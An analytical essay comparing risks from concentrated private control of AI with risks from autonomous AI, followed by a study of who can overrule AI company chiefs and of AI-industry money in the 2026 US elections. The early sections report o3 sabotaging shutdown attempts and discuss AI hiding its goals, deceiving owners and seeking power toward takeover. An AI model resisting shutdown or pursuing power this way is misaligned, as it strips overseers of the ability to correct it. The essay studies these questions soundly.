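# Concentrated private control of AI and autonomous AI: are they distinct risks?

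## The two risks and what would make them distinct

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence often discuss two risks together. The first is that a few people who own or direct AI systems might gain economic and political power that nobody else can check. The second is that an AI system might pursue goals that nobody chose and resist the people who try to stop it. Either could leave most people with no say over their future, and both involve large numbers of AI systems doing work that once needed the cooperation of many humans. But the first risk comes from people, whom a court can summon and a board can dismiss, while the second comes from software that its own makers failed to control. Whether the same laws and institutions can deal with both risks depends on how much this difference matters.

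### Terms

Owner-control risk is the danger that one person or a small group gains power that others cannot check by owning or commanding AI systems. Rose Hadshar gives a fictional example in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A US company, "Apex AI", is the first to build AI that matches human scientists at AI research. The government then puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and a second company draft most proposals and evaluate the options, so the executives don't need to seize the council openly, though they could.

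That story is an extreme case. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) use the word "extreme" only when AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes entrenched so that nobody can contest or reverse it. Owner-control risk requires only power that others cannot check, even if it reaches no further than one company or one country.

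Autonomous-AI risk is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and resists correction. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, give a harmless example of an unintended goal. Developers trained a program to win a simple video-game race in which a coin always lay along the way. The program learned to go for the coin, and when the coin appeared off the shortest route, it went after it and sometimes lost. Fenwick and Qureshi also cite Palisade Research's finding of resistance to correction in OpenAI's model o3, which tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down, sometimes even after an explicit instruction to allow them.

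Getting from there to a takeover, meaning the seizure of decisive political power, takes a further argument. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged and has plenty of resources. A system that plans well will notice this, and that humans may want to switch it off. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider two objections. The first is that moderate resources may serve most goals about as well as enormous ones, while a bid for domination has downsides. They answer that the downsides would be small for a system far superior to humans, and that an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no point at which more power stops helping. The second is that trained systems may act from a collection of situational habits rather than a single goal. They answer that planning is too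 useful for a very capable system to lack, and that the habits training selects for usefulness may include grabbing power. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

AI capital means the chips, data centres, models and company shares that earn income from AI. When a firm stops paying clerks and pays a model provider instead, the money goes to the owners of these assets. A few companies already dominate parts of the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But companies have many shareholders, and earning money from AI is different from controlling it. A pension fund can collect income from Nvidia stock without directing any AI system,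 and an executive who owns few shares may direct thousands of them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that a person or group intends it to have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this person or group the "alignment target". The definition doesn't specify who the target should be. If an airline trains its booking assistant to steer customers towards the most expensive fares, the assistant is working as intended with the airline as its target, even though a customer who found out would call it broken.

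### Why alignment leaves owner-control risk open

If researchers solved alignment completely, the risk from autonomous AI would largely disappear, because a system that reliably does what a person or group wants has no reason to act against them. But whoever gives the system orders would still control its power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Any subset of the people an AGI is aligned to (its alignment target) can use the system for its own benefit. The aims of everyone else carry no weight in what the system does, so nothing limits how badly they may fare. The main premise comes from the case for autonomous-AI risk. Anyone who accepts that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also accept that the people controlling an obedient one could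 too.

The two philosophers themselves suggest choosing a wider *A*, one that includes every being whose interests matter morally. The meaning of the word "alignment" therefore proves nothing about misuse. What happens depends on who picks the target, and the builders of a system have strong incentives to choose themselves as the target. The main training methods would not prevent this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer, so other raters with other instructions would produce a different model by the same procedure. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a variant in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

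Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a kind of alignment with someone other than the user. This training restrains customers imperfectly and hardly restrains the company, which can overwrite it with a small amount of further training.

How much an owner gains also depends on the type of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where the system's goals match the target's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match as the target's goals change. A person who plans to take power over several years, revising the plan along the way, needs dynamic alignment. Partial alignment might be good enough to prevent an AI takeover but too poor to support a dictator's plans, or it might leave most of the takeover risk in place and still permit a single catastrophic misuse. They conclude that, other things being equal, better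 alignment lowers the risk of an AI takeover and raises the risk of misuse by people, though this tradeoff varies with the technique.

The risk from an AI's owners also depends on whether alignment is solved. Hadshar points out that would-be usurpers may hesitate to rely on AI if they fear it will turn on them, so unsolved alignment gives some protection.

These points apply most strongly to a single owner whose system could overpower everyone else's. When several companies sell systems of similar ability, as they do in 2026, an obedient system gives its owner an advantage over rivals with obedient systems of their own, but that advantage falls far short of domination. Whether the systems will remain similar in ability is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining alignment.

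### Four tests

Two risks can be alike in one respect and differ in another. Burglary and embezzlement both lose a bank money, but the bank treats them as separate problems because a thicker vault door doesn't stop a dishonest cashier. For concentrated private control of AI and autonomous AI, four respects matter: whose goal the system pursues, how the power-seeker gains power, what harm follows, and which remedy works.

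The two risks differ by definition in whose goals the system pursues. An owner's system pursues the owner's goals, while a rogue system pursues goals that no human gave it. This difference helps to sort cases, but it cannot show that the distinction is worth making, because any two terms can be defined to differ. Some cases are also hard to sort. If an executive tells a system to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the system bribes an official without being asked, the system chose the bribe itself but was pursuing the executive's goal.

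The routes to power overlap more. Hadshar describes three routes for people: using AI to seize control of existing institutions, growing rich enough to influence or bypass them, and interfering with other people's ability to understand what is happening. Fenwick and Qureshi imagine millions of copies of one AI system, all with the same hidden goals, which earn money, do research and multiply until the economy depends on them. Both people and AI systems could use hacking and persuasion. But an owner starts with legal title, money, staff and perhaps government contracts, and can do a good deal in the open, while a rogue system starts with none of these and has to deceive its owner as well as everyone else.

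A private group and an autonomous AI would both have to get past the same checks on their power. Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of working notes, develops Nora Ammann's suggestion that the risk comes mainly from the undermining of old checks and balances. Law and elections are formal checks. People's access to information is also a check, as are money and military force when many actors have some of each. AI could make some actors so much stronger that these checks fail, and losing one makes the next easier to erode.

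Either risk could leave the great majority of people politically powerless. Under owner control, some humans would remain in charge, and they might rule as tyrants or keep the population well fed but without a vote that counts. After an AI takeover, no human might have any power, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include human extinction among the possible outcomes.

Some remedies address both risks, while others reduce one and increase the other. Alignment audits, which examine a model for hidden or unintended goals, could help with both. Hadshar argues that they make it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives, and they might also expose a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Competition policy involves a tradeoff. A sole developer with no rivals has less reason to skimp on safety, which lowers autonomous-AI risk, but its concentrated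 control raises owner-control risk. A remedy can also shift owner-control risk from one group to another, since closer government oversight of AI companies makes a power grab harder for executives and easier for officials. Whether the remedies differ matters more to a legislature than the other three tests, because if the same institutions worked equally well against both risks, it could ignore the differences in goal and route.

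### How existing lists divide the matter

In a note to her 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, Hadshar writes that there is no clean distinction between human and AI power concentration and that many scenarios will involve some of both. 80,000 Hours nonetheless covers power-seeking AI in a separate profile, which suggests a firmer boundary than she believes in. She limits her profile to humans because some of the dynamics are specific to human actors, because finer categories help, and because the organisation already had profiles on AI systems gaining power.

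Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time). In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses a thought experiment to identify five risks. Some 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and a national security adviser has to decide what to worry about. The first worry is that the newcomers may have hostile intentions of their own, which Amodei calls autonomy risks. The second and third apply if they simply follow instructions. Terrorists might use some of them for destruction, or the dictator or company that built and controls them might use them to dominate the world. Fourth, even if they attack nobody, they could disrupt the economy by causing mass unemployment or concentrating wealth. The fifth worry is the indirect effects of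 very rapid change.

Owner-control risk has no single place on this list. Part of it falls under the seizure of power, and the rest is in a subsection of the economic chapter, next to job losses. There Amodei describes a small group whose wealth lets it control government policy, while ordinary citizens lose their leverage because the economy no longer needs them. He distinguishes this from disempowerment by AI and from disempowerment by a government's force or coercion. He wants export controls on chips and legal limits on surveillance and propaganda to counter seizure, and progressive taxation and philanthropy to counter concentrated wealth. His split within owner-control risk therefore passes the tests of route and remedy, even though both parts serve the owner's goal. His ranking of possible power-seekers deserves more caution because he runs an AI company, and he admits that the subject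 is awkward for him. He ranks AI companies fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic states with large data centres.

Amodei takes a milder view of the autonomy risk than the argument from useful intermediate goals would suggest. He thinks proponents of that argument mistake a vague claim about incentives for a proof, and that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He is concerned because AI systems have a record of strange and unwanted behaviour, some of which could become both persistent and destructive as the systems grow more capable.

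A July 2026 blog post, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, also lists loss of control and the concentration of power among a few humans as separate families of bad outcomes, and describes its families as "non-mutually-exclusive".

### The case for a single category

Others would drop the distinction. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) observed that nearly everyone in the field separates misuse, where humans do bad things with AI, from misalignment, where AI systems decide to do bad things, and asked what would happen if they stopped. His reason is that the more a system can do by itself, the more misusing it amounts to telling it to act autonomously. According to an abstract of the talk, he proposes to speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that pursue power illegitimately together. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay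 on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and treats all the main harms from AI as instances of one phenomenon, the concentration of power in and through AI. Its largely political purpose is to unite people who worry about present harms with those who worry about future ones.

Ngo is right that the two risks can look identical while the system is running. An observer who sees AI agents breaking into a ministry's computers may be unable to tell whether somebody sent them. The difference appears when the person in charge orders the agents to stop. Arresting or dismissing that person, or taking away their access, is a remedy only if the agents obey. Otherwise, somebody has to find a way to shut the agents down.

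In her notes, Hadshar seriously considers treating the two risks as a single category, but decides against it. She draws a grid with two axes: whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and whether somebody sought it or it accumulated through dynamics that nobody planned. Both axes are spectrums, and she sees little use in drawing exact boundaries. She finds the distinction between deliberate and emergent more informative than the one between sudden and gradual. Politicians who spend ten years dismantling a democracy are acting slowly but deliberately. Competing companies that release a superhumanly persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it could disempower most people within months, without anyone intending to. To tell deliberate from emergent, she asks whether it helps to imagine an actor consciously trying to bring the concentration about. When a reader objected that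 every system that survives must seek power in some sense, she conceded that "emergent" is a vague term but kept the distinction.

The definition of owner-control risk does not require anyone to plot for power. Owners of AI capital could end up with power that nobody can check merely because their assets earned high returns, with no conspiracy for an investigator to find.

Hadshar has two reasons for not merging all the risks into one category. The first, which is partly a matter of taste, is that she finds more granular categories useful. The second is stronger. A takeover by misaligned AI might concentrate power in a few hands, and so might gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. But either might instead produce what she calls a power shift, in which many actors still hold power and none of them is human. She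 does not know how likely that is. If it happened, breaking up every monopoly would leave humans no better off.

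## Who can overrule the head of an AI company

If someone misuses an AI system that follows orders, the simplest remedy is to take away that person's authority to give orders. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him.

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, hold most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove them. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic do not have a majority of votes and answer to boards that others appoint. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days.

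### Meta

Meta has dual-class shares, with one class carrying more votes per share, so a minority owner can hold a majority of the votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founder owns 13 with ten votes each and the public owns 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 13% of the equity but 130 of the 217 votes, about 60%. Holders of ten-vote shares have a majority whenever those shares make up more than one eleventh of the total. The founder could therefore sell three of his 13 shares, which would normally become one-vote shares on sale, and still outvote everybody else.

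Zuckerberg's real position is close to this. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a statement by a British pension investor before Meta's annual meeting, puts his share at around 61% of the votes and about 13% of the economic interest. At the meeting on 27 May 2026, Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten each, so the Class B shares carried about 66% of the votes present. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, so he would have won by almost two to one even if every Class A holder at the meeting had voted against him.

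Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists twelve directors, eleven of whom the company classes as independent. The board could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then vote the directors out and elect others who would reappoint him. The directors know this when they decide whether to oppose him.

At the same meeting, shareholders asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years, in a proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. In another proposal, shareholders asked only that Meta publish voting results separately for each class, so that anyone could see how investors other than Zuckerberg had voted. The board opposed both, arguing that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that existing disclosures were sufficient. Barchart (2026) reported that the outside investors' proposals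 failed. They could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support, so the result is weak evidence of what the other owners want.

An unhappy shareholder can still sell, complain in public or sue. Widespread selling would make Zuckerberg poorer, but he would keep all his votes.

### SpaceX and Tesla

Musk has more protection at SpaceX than Zuckerberg has at Meta. SpaceX acquired xAI after xAI had merged with the social network X, so one company now combines rockets, satellites, a frontier AI developer and a large platform for political news. It also rents out computing power. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, is contracted to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

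SpaceX filed for a stock-market listing in May 2026 and completed it in June. At the time of the filing, Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). Two further provisions would protect him even if that percentage fell. Class B holders elect a majority of the board however everyone else votes (Fortune, 2026), and only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Pension-fund overseers objected in a letter that he could lose his position only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026).

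This also means that SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them. The charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete with SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, a status that exempts companies with a dominant voter from some requirements for independent oversight. Public shareholders have a claim on SpaceX's future profits but very little say in how Musk runs the company.

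Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, has only one class of shares, and he owns a minority of them, so the other shareholders could remove him by electing directors willing to do it. In November 2025 shareholders instead approved a new pay award for him, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favour. It could give him about 424 million more shares, roughly 12% of the company, in twelve instalments. For each instalment, Tesla must reach both a market value and an operating target. The market values rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and the operating targets include 20 million vehicles delivered, a million robots and a million robotaxis in service. The full award would be worth around $1 trillion.

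Musk presented the award partly as a question of control. On an earnings call in October 2025, he said he did not want to build a large "robot army" at Tesla if shareholders could later push him out, and that he wanted a strong influence over it. This statement is unusually direct evidence on owner-control risk, because he was asking for votes on account of the machines the company might build.

Tesla's public shareholders have also lost some of their access to the courts. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled an earlier pay award after an investor who owned nine shares sued. The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025. By then, Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas and adopted a rule that only holders of at least 3% of its stock, a stake worth over $30 billion, may sue directors on the company's behalf.

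The Insider put Musk's net worth above $800 billion in early February 2026, before SpaceX listed, so that figure is probably out of date. The pension-fund overseers said he held 42% of SpaceX's equity. A stake of about that size would have been worth roughly $700 billion at the June offer price, not counting his Tesla shares.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later raised money through a subsidiary in which investors and employees held stakes. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but elected no directors, and Altman, the chief executive, held no equity. On paper, the board's power was the strongest check on any head of a leading AI company, because the directors had a duty to a mission of benefiting humanity and no shareholder could replace them.

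On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying without examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision just before the public did, soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them had money at stake, since the company had been arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

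The directors had acted within their legal powers, and no court overturned their decision to remove Altman. It failed because most of OpenAI's value lay in its employees' knowledge, and they could leave together for a rich employer ready to hire them. The directors also refused to explain themselves, so employees who might have sided with them had no grounds for doing so. A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he regained his seat on the board in March 2024.

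Employees may not always have this much influence. If AI systems come to do most of a company's research, threatening to resign will give them less leverage. That would help a board that wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive, but also a chief executive whose staff had turned against him.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its subsidiary as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, a power its equity alone would not have given it. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to take precautions and can halt the release of a model. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California,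 the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

The foundation can lawfully remove Altman by replacing the company directors who keep him. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging their own decisions if they considered whether that board had failed to restrain him. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, is an exception because he serves on the foundation's board and only observes the company's. The attorneys general are a further check because they are public officials whom neither Altman nor the investors appoint.

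Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, went to court instead. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had abandoned the charitable purpose he had given money for. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and the lawsuit has not undone the new structure.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, designed a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose most of the company's board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the main innovation. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect directors. The number of directors they elect rose in stages to a majority of the board. The design calls for five trustees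 with no financial interest in the company.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes who chose each director shortly before the company listed. Of the seven board seats, the trust filled four, the holders of common stock filled two, and the holders of preferred stock, mainly investors, filled one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held the two common seats. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. If the six directors had split evenly on whether to dismiss Amodei, with the three trust appointees on one side, he would have decided the result unless conflict-of-interest rules had barred him from voting. The trust needs to keep all four of its seats filled to have a majority.

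NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees do not manage the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive themselves. They would have to act through the directors, replacing any who refused to dismiss him. The trustees also choose their own successors, so Amodei and the investors have no say in the choice, but neither does the public.

It is harder to tell how secure the trust's powers are. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting its Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The terms for doing so are in the trust agreement, which was still private in October 2026.

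#### What the listing changed

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Until then its founders had no extra votes. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them some, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The details are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

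The seven founders jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. The share pays nothing and always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, and strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes.

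Under dual-class control, a founder with ten-vote shares loses influence if he sells enough of them or if the company issues enough new stock. The Class F share's votes adjust to keep its weight at 50.1%, whatever the founders own and however many shares the company issues.

Amodei controls that share jointly with the other six founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and that a majority normally decides, so four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the votes. If the founders deadlock, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days. The group can therefore shrink to three members and keep the share, in which case two founders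 might be enough to direct most of the votes.

The trust still elects and removes four of the seven directors, so it could have Amodei dismissed even if every founder objected. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, at which point the trust would take over.

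On this reading, Anthropic has given legal power to the kind of alliance between a chief executive and his staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Amodei, the other founders and their staff could prevail by voting, without having to threaten to destroy the company by leaving it, as Altman and his staff did. The arrangement might stop a mistaken board from wrecking the company, but it would also weaken the trust in the case where the trust matters most, when a chief executive has gone wrong and his colleagues still believe in him. It would not protect a chief executive whose co-founders or employees had turned against him, which makes Amodei easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg.

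Ordinary investors gained little from this. Their Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general votes, and the founders own some of those shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic, like SpaceX, is a controlled company, and that it has used the controlled-company exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. It also reports that once the founders leave, the board will divide into three groups with overlapping three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it also slows shareholders who have good reasons to change the board.

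#### Amodei's discomfort and the founders' pledge

On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power under way in the AI industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He thought it was partly random who ended up leading the companies. He had written in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny, and that a company could use its products to manipulate its millions of users.

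Nine months after the podcast, Amodei and six colleagues acquired a majority of the general votes, which issuing new shares cannot dilute. The company asked its shareholders to approve this arrangement. It can be reconciled with what he said on the podcast if he thinks the power is safer with a trust and seven founders than with stock market investors. But that is a claim about his own group's trustworthiness, and outsiders have reason to want more than his word.

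The essay also announced that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei at the end of September 2026, including certain stock options, and between 241 and 244 million for each of the other six founders. At the offer price of $83, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion. To keep the pledge, he would have to give away about $16 billion of that, which would leave him with about $4 billion.

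The pledge addresses the concern about wealth inequality raised in the essay and, if the founders keep it, limits what they can spend on politics for themselves. But it doesn't reduce their control of the company. Zuckerberg's votes come with his shares, while the founders' Class F share has no economic value and doesn't depend on how much other stock they own. They could give away all their wealth and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

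### Does founder control make AI safer?

Defenders of founder control usually argue that it lets a company plan further ahead than the stock market would. Meta's spending is some evidence for this. According to its proxy statement, 18% of its 2025 costs, about $21 billion, went to Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Few chief executives without a majority of shareholder votes could spend so much each year on a project that has lost money for so long. Railpen responds by citing research that any early advantages of dual-class share structures fade quickly, which is an argument for giving them an expiry date.

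AI companies also make a safety argument that a developer may have to withhold a profitable model or stop training one, and that shareholders who care mainly about returns might punish it for doing so. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. In a message on the day of the listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

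This argument has some force, because a chief executive who fears being fired over one bad quarter will find it harder to keep such a promise. But founder control only allows a founder to forgo profit, and whether he does depends on what he wants. Zuckerberg's voting majority let him spend billions on headsets, and it would also let him ignore a warning from his own safety staff.

The record so far gives little reason to think that founders need special votes. Earlier in 2026, before its founders had such votes, Anthropic refused terms that the US government wanted. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training that year, and no founder holds a voting majority at OpenAI. These cases are imperfect evidence, because both companies were still private and had fewer impatient shareholders. How Anthropic acts under the pressure of a daily share price will be a better test.

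Voting control protects a founder only from shareholders, and much of the pressure on an AI company comes from elsewhere. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Even during a long pause, it would still have to meet those commitments, whoever controlled the board. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI, and that it will not unilaterally slow the pace of development. If that is right, competition limits what the founders can do with their freedom from shareholders.

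Anthropic and OpenAI must balance their investors' interests against a wider public benefit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to do so. People harmed by a company's AI may have other legal claims, but they have no right to enforce its mission. Anthropic's trust partly makes up for this because its members have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz doubts that they are the right people to make the most technical judgements, and describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

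The power to remove a chief executive also matters for autonomous-AI risk. Suppose a company's engineers suspect a model of hiding its goals, and shutting it down would cost billions of dollars. A chief executive whom nobody can overrule could order the shutdown immediately, without persuading investors. If a chief executive instead preferred to believe the model was safe, Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation could replace directors who went along with him. At SpaceX, the shareholders and directors could not vote him out.

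## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

A founder whom shareholders can't dismiss still has to obey the law, which elected politicians write. Two rival political networks together spent more than $100 million to influence who won the 2026 US elections. Most of the known money came from people who own, run, finance or work for AI companies.

This case involves only the risk from concentrated private control. The donors used ordinary tools such as advertising to get what they wanted. No AI system pursued goals of its own, so an alignment audit of their companies' models would have found nothing relevant. American law permits the spending they relied on, though a watchdog disputes one of their practices.

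### The committees

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. It has to name its donors, but a nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can keep its donors secret and still give money to a super PAC.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state AI laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The lead committee's filing for January to March 2026, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (Leading the Future, 2026),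 lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $51.1 million in cash at the end of March. In those three months the committee bought no campaign advertising but gave $10 million to other political committees. Its affiliates Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, do most of the campaigning.

The network's own totals are higher than federal filings support. It claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, NOTUS reported, a figure that includes nonprofit groups. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of federal filings, counts $80.8 million raised over the whole campaign and $37.3 million spent for or against particular candidates. Counts that include other spending reach at least $54 million.

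Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Public First was founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and wants stricter regulation. Like Leading the Future, it has a separate committee for each party. By late October, Dario Amodei had given it $1 million and five other Anthropic employees had given about $2.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Anthropic gave $40 million to the parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) says this money pays for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election.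 But a gift reserved for education can free other donors' money for campaigning.

Most of Public First Action's donors other than Anthropic are unknown. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million, of which Anthropic had given only its first $20 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects to groups that keep their donors secret while sending money to super PACs.

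Anthropic wants governments to have the power to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and, ultimately, block the release of dangerous models. Critics suspect that the policies it supports would also help its business. For instance, rules that are expensive to follow could hurt smaller competitors more.

Meta concentrated on state elections. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four super PACs, with spending starting in Texas and Illinois. Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in a statement quoted by Quartz. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found only $1.9 million in expenditures by June, so Meta seems to have spent little of the money at first. Most of the $65 million in effect belongs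 to Meta's outside shareholders, who cannot outvote Zuckerberg if they dislike how he uses it.

### Three races

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win in November. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

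Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, on 23 June. Lasher led 39% to 35% when the Associated Press called the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The margin was small enough for the attacks to have mattered, but Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The governor and the retiring congressman also supported Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the industry kept a prominent regulator out of Congress but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place. Lasher won the seat in November.

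The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports both decisions. The employees who had helped bring Altman back in 2023 could evidently also restrain a senior executive's political spending. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

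The network spent the most on a competitive general election race in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, had been appointed to the Senate seat of her brother, Lindsey Graham, after he died in July. American Mission and Building the Future, a committee formed late in the campaign to support data centres, spent roughly $5 million to back her. Her opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

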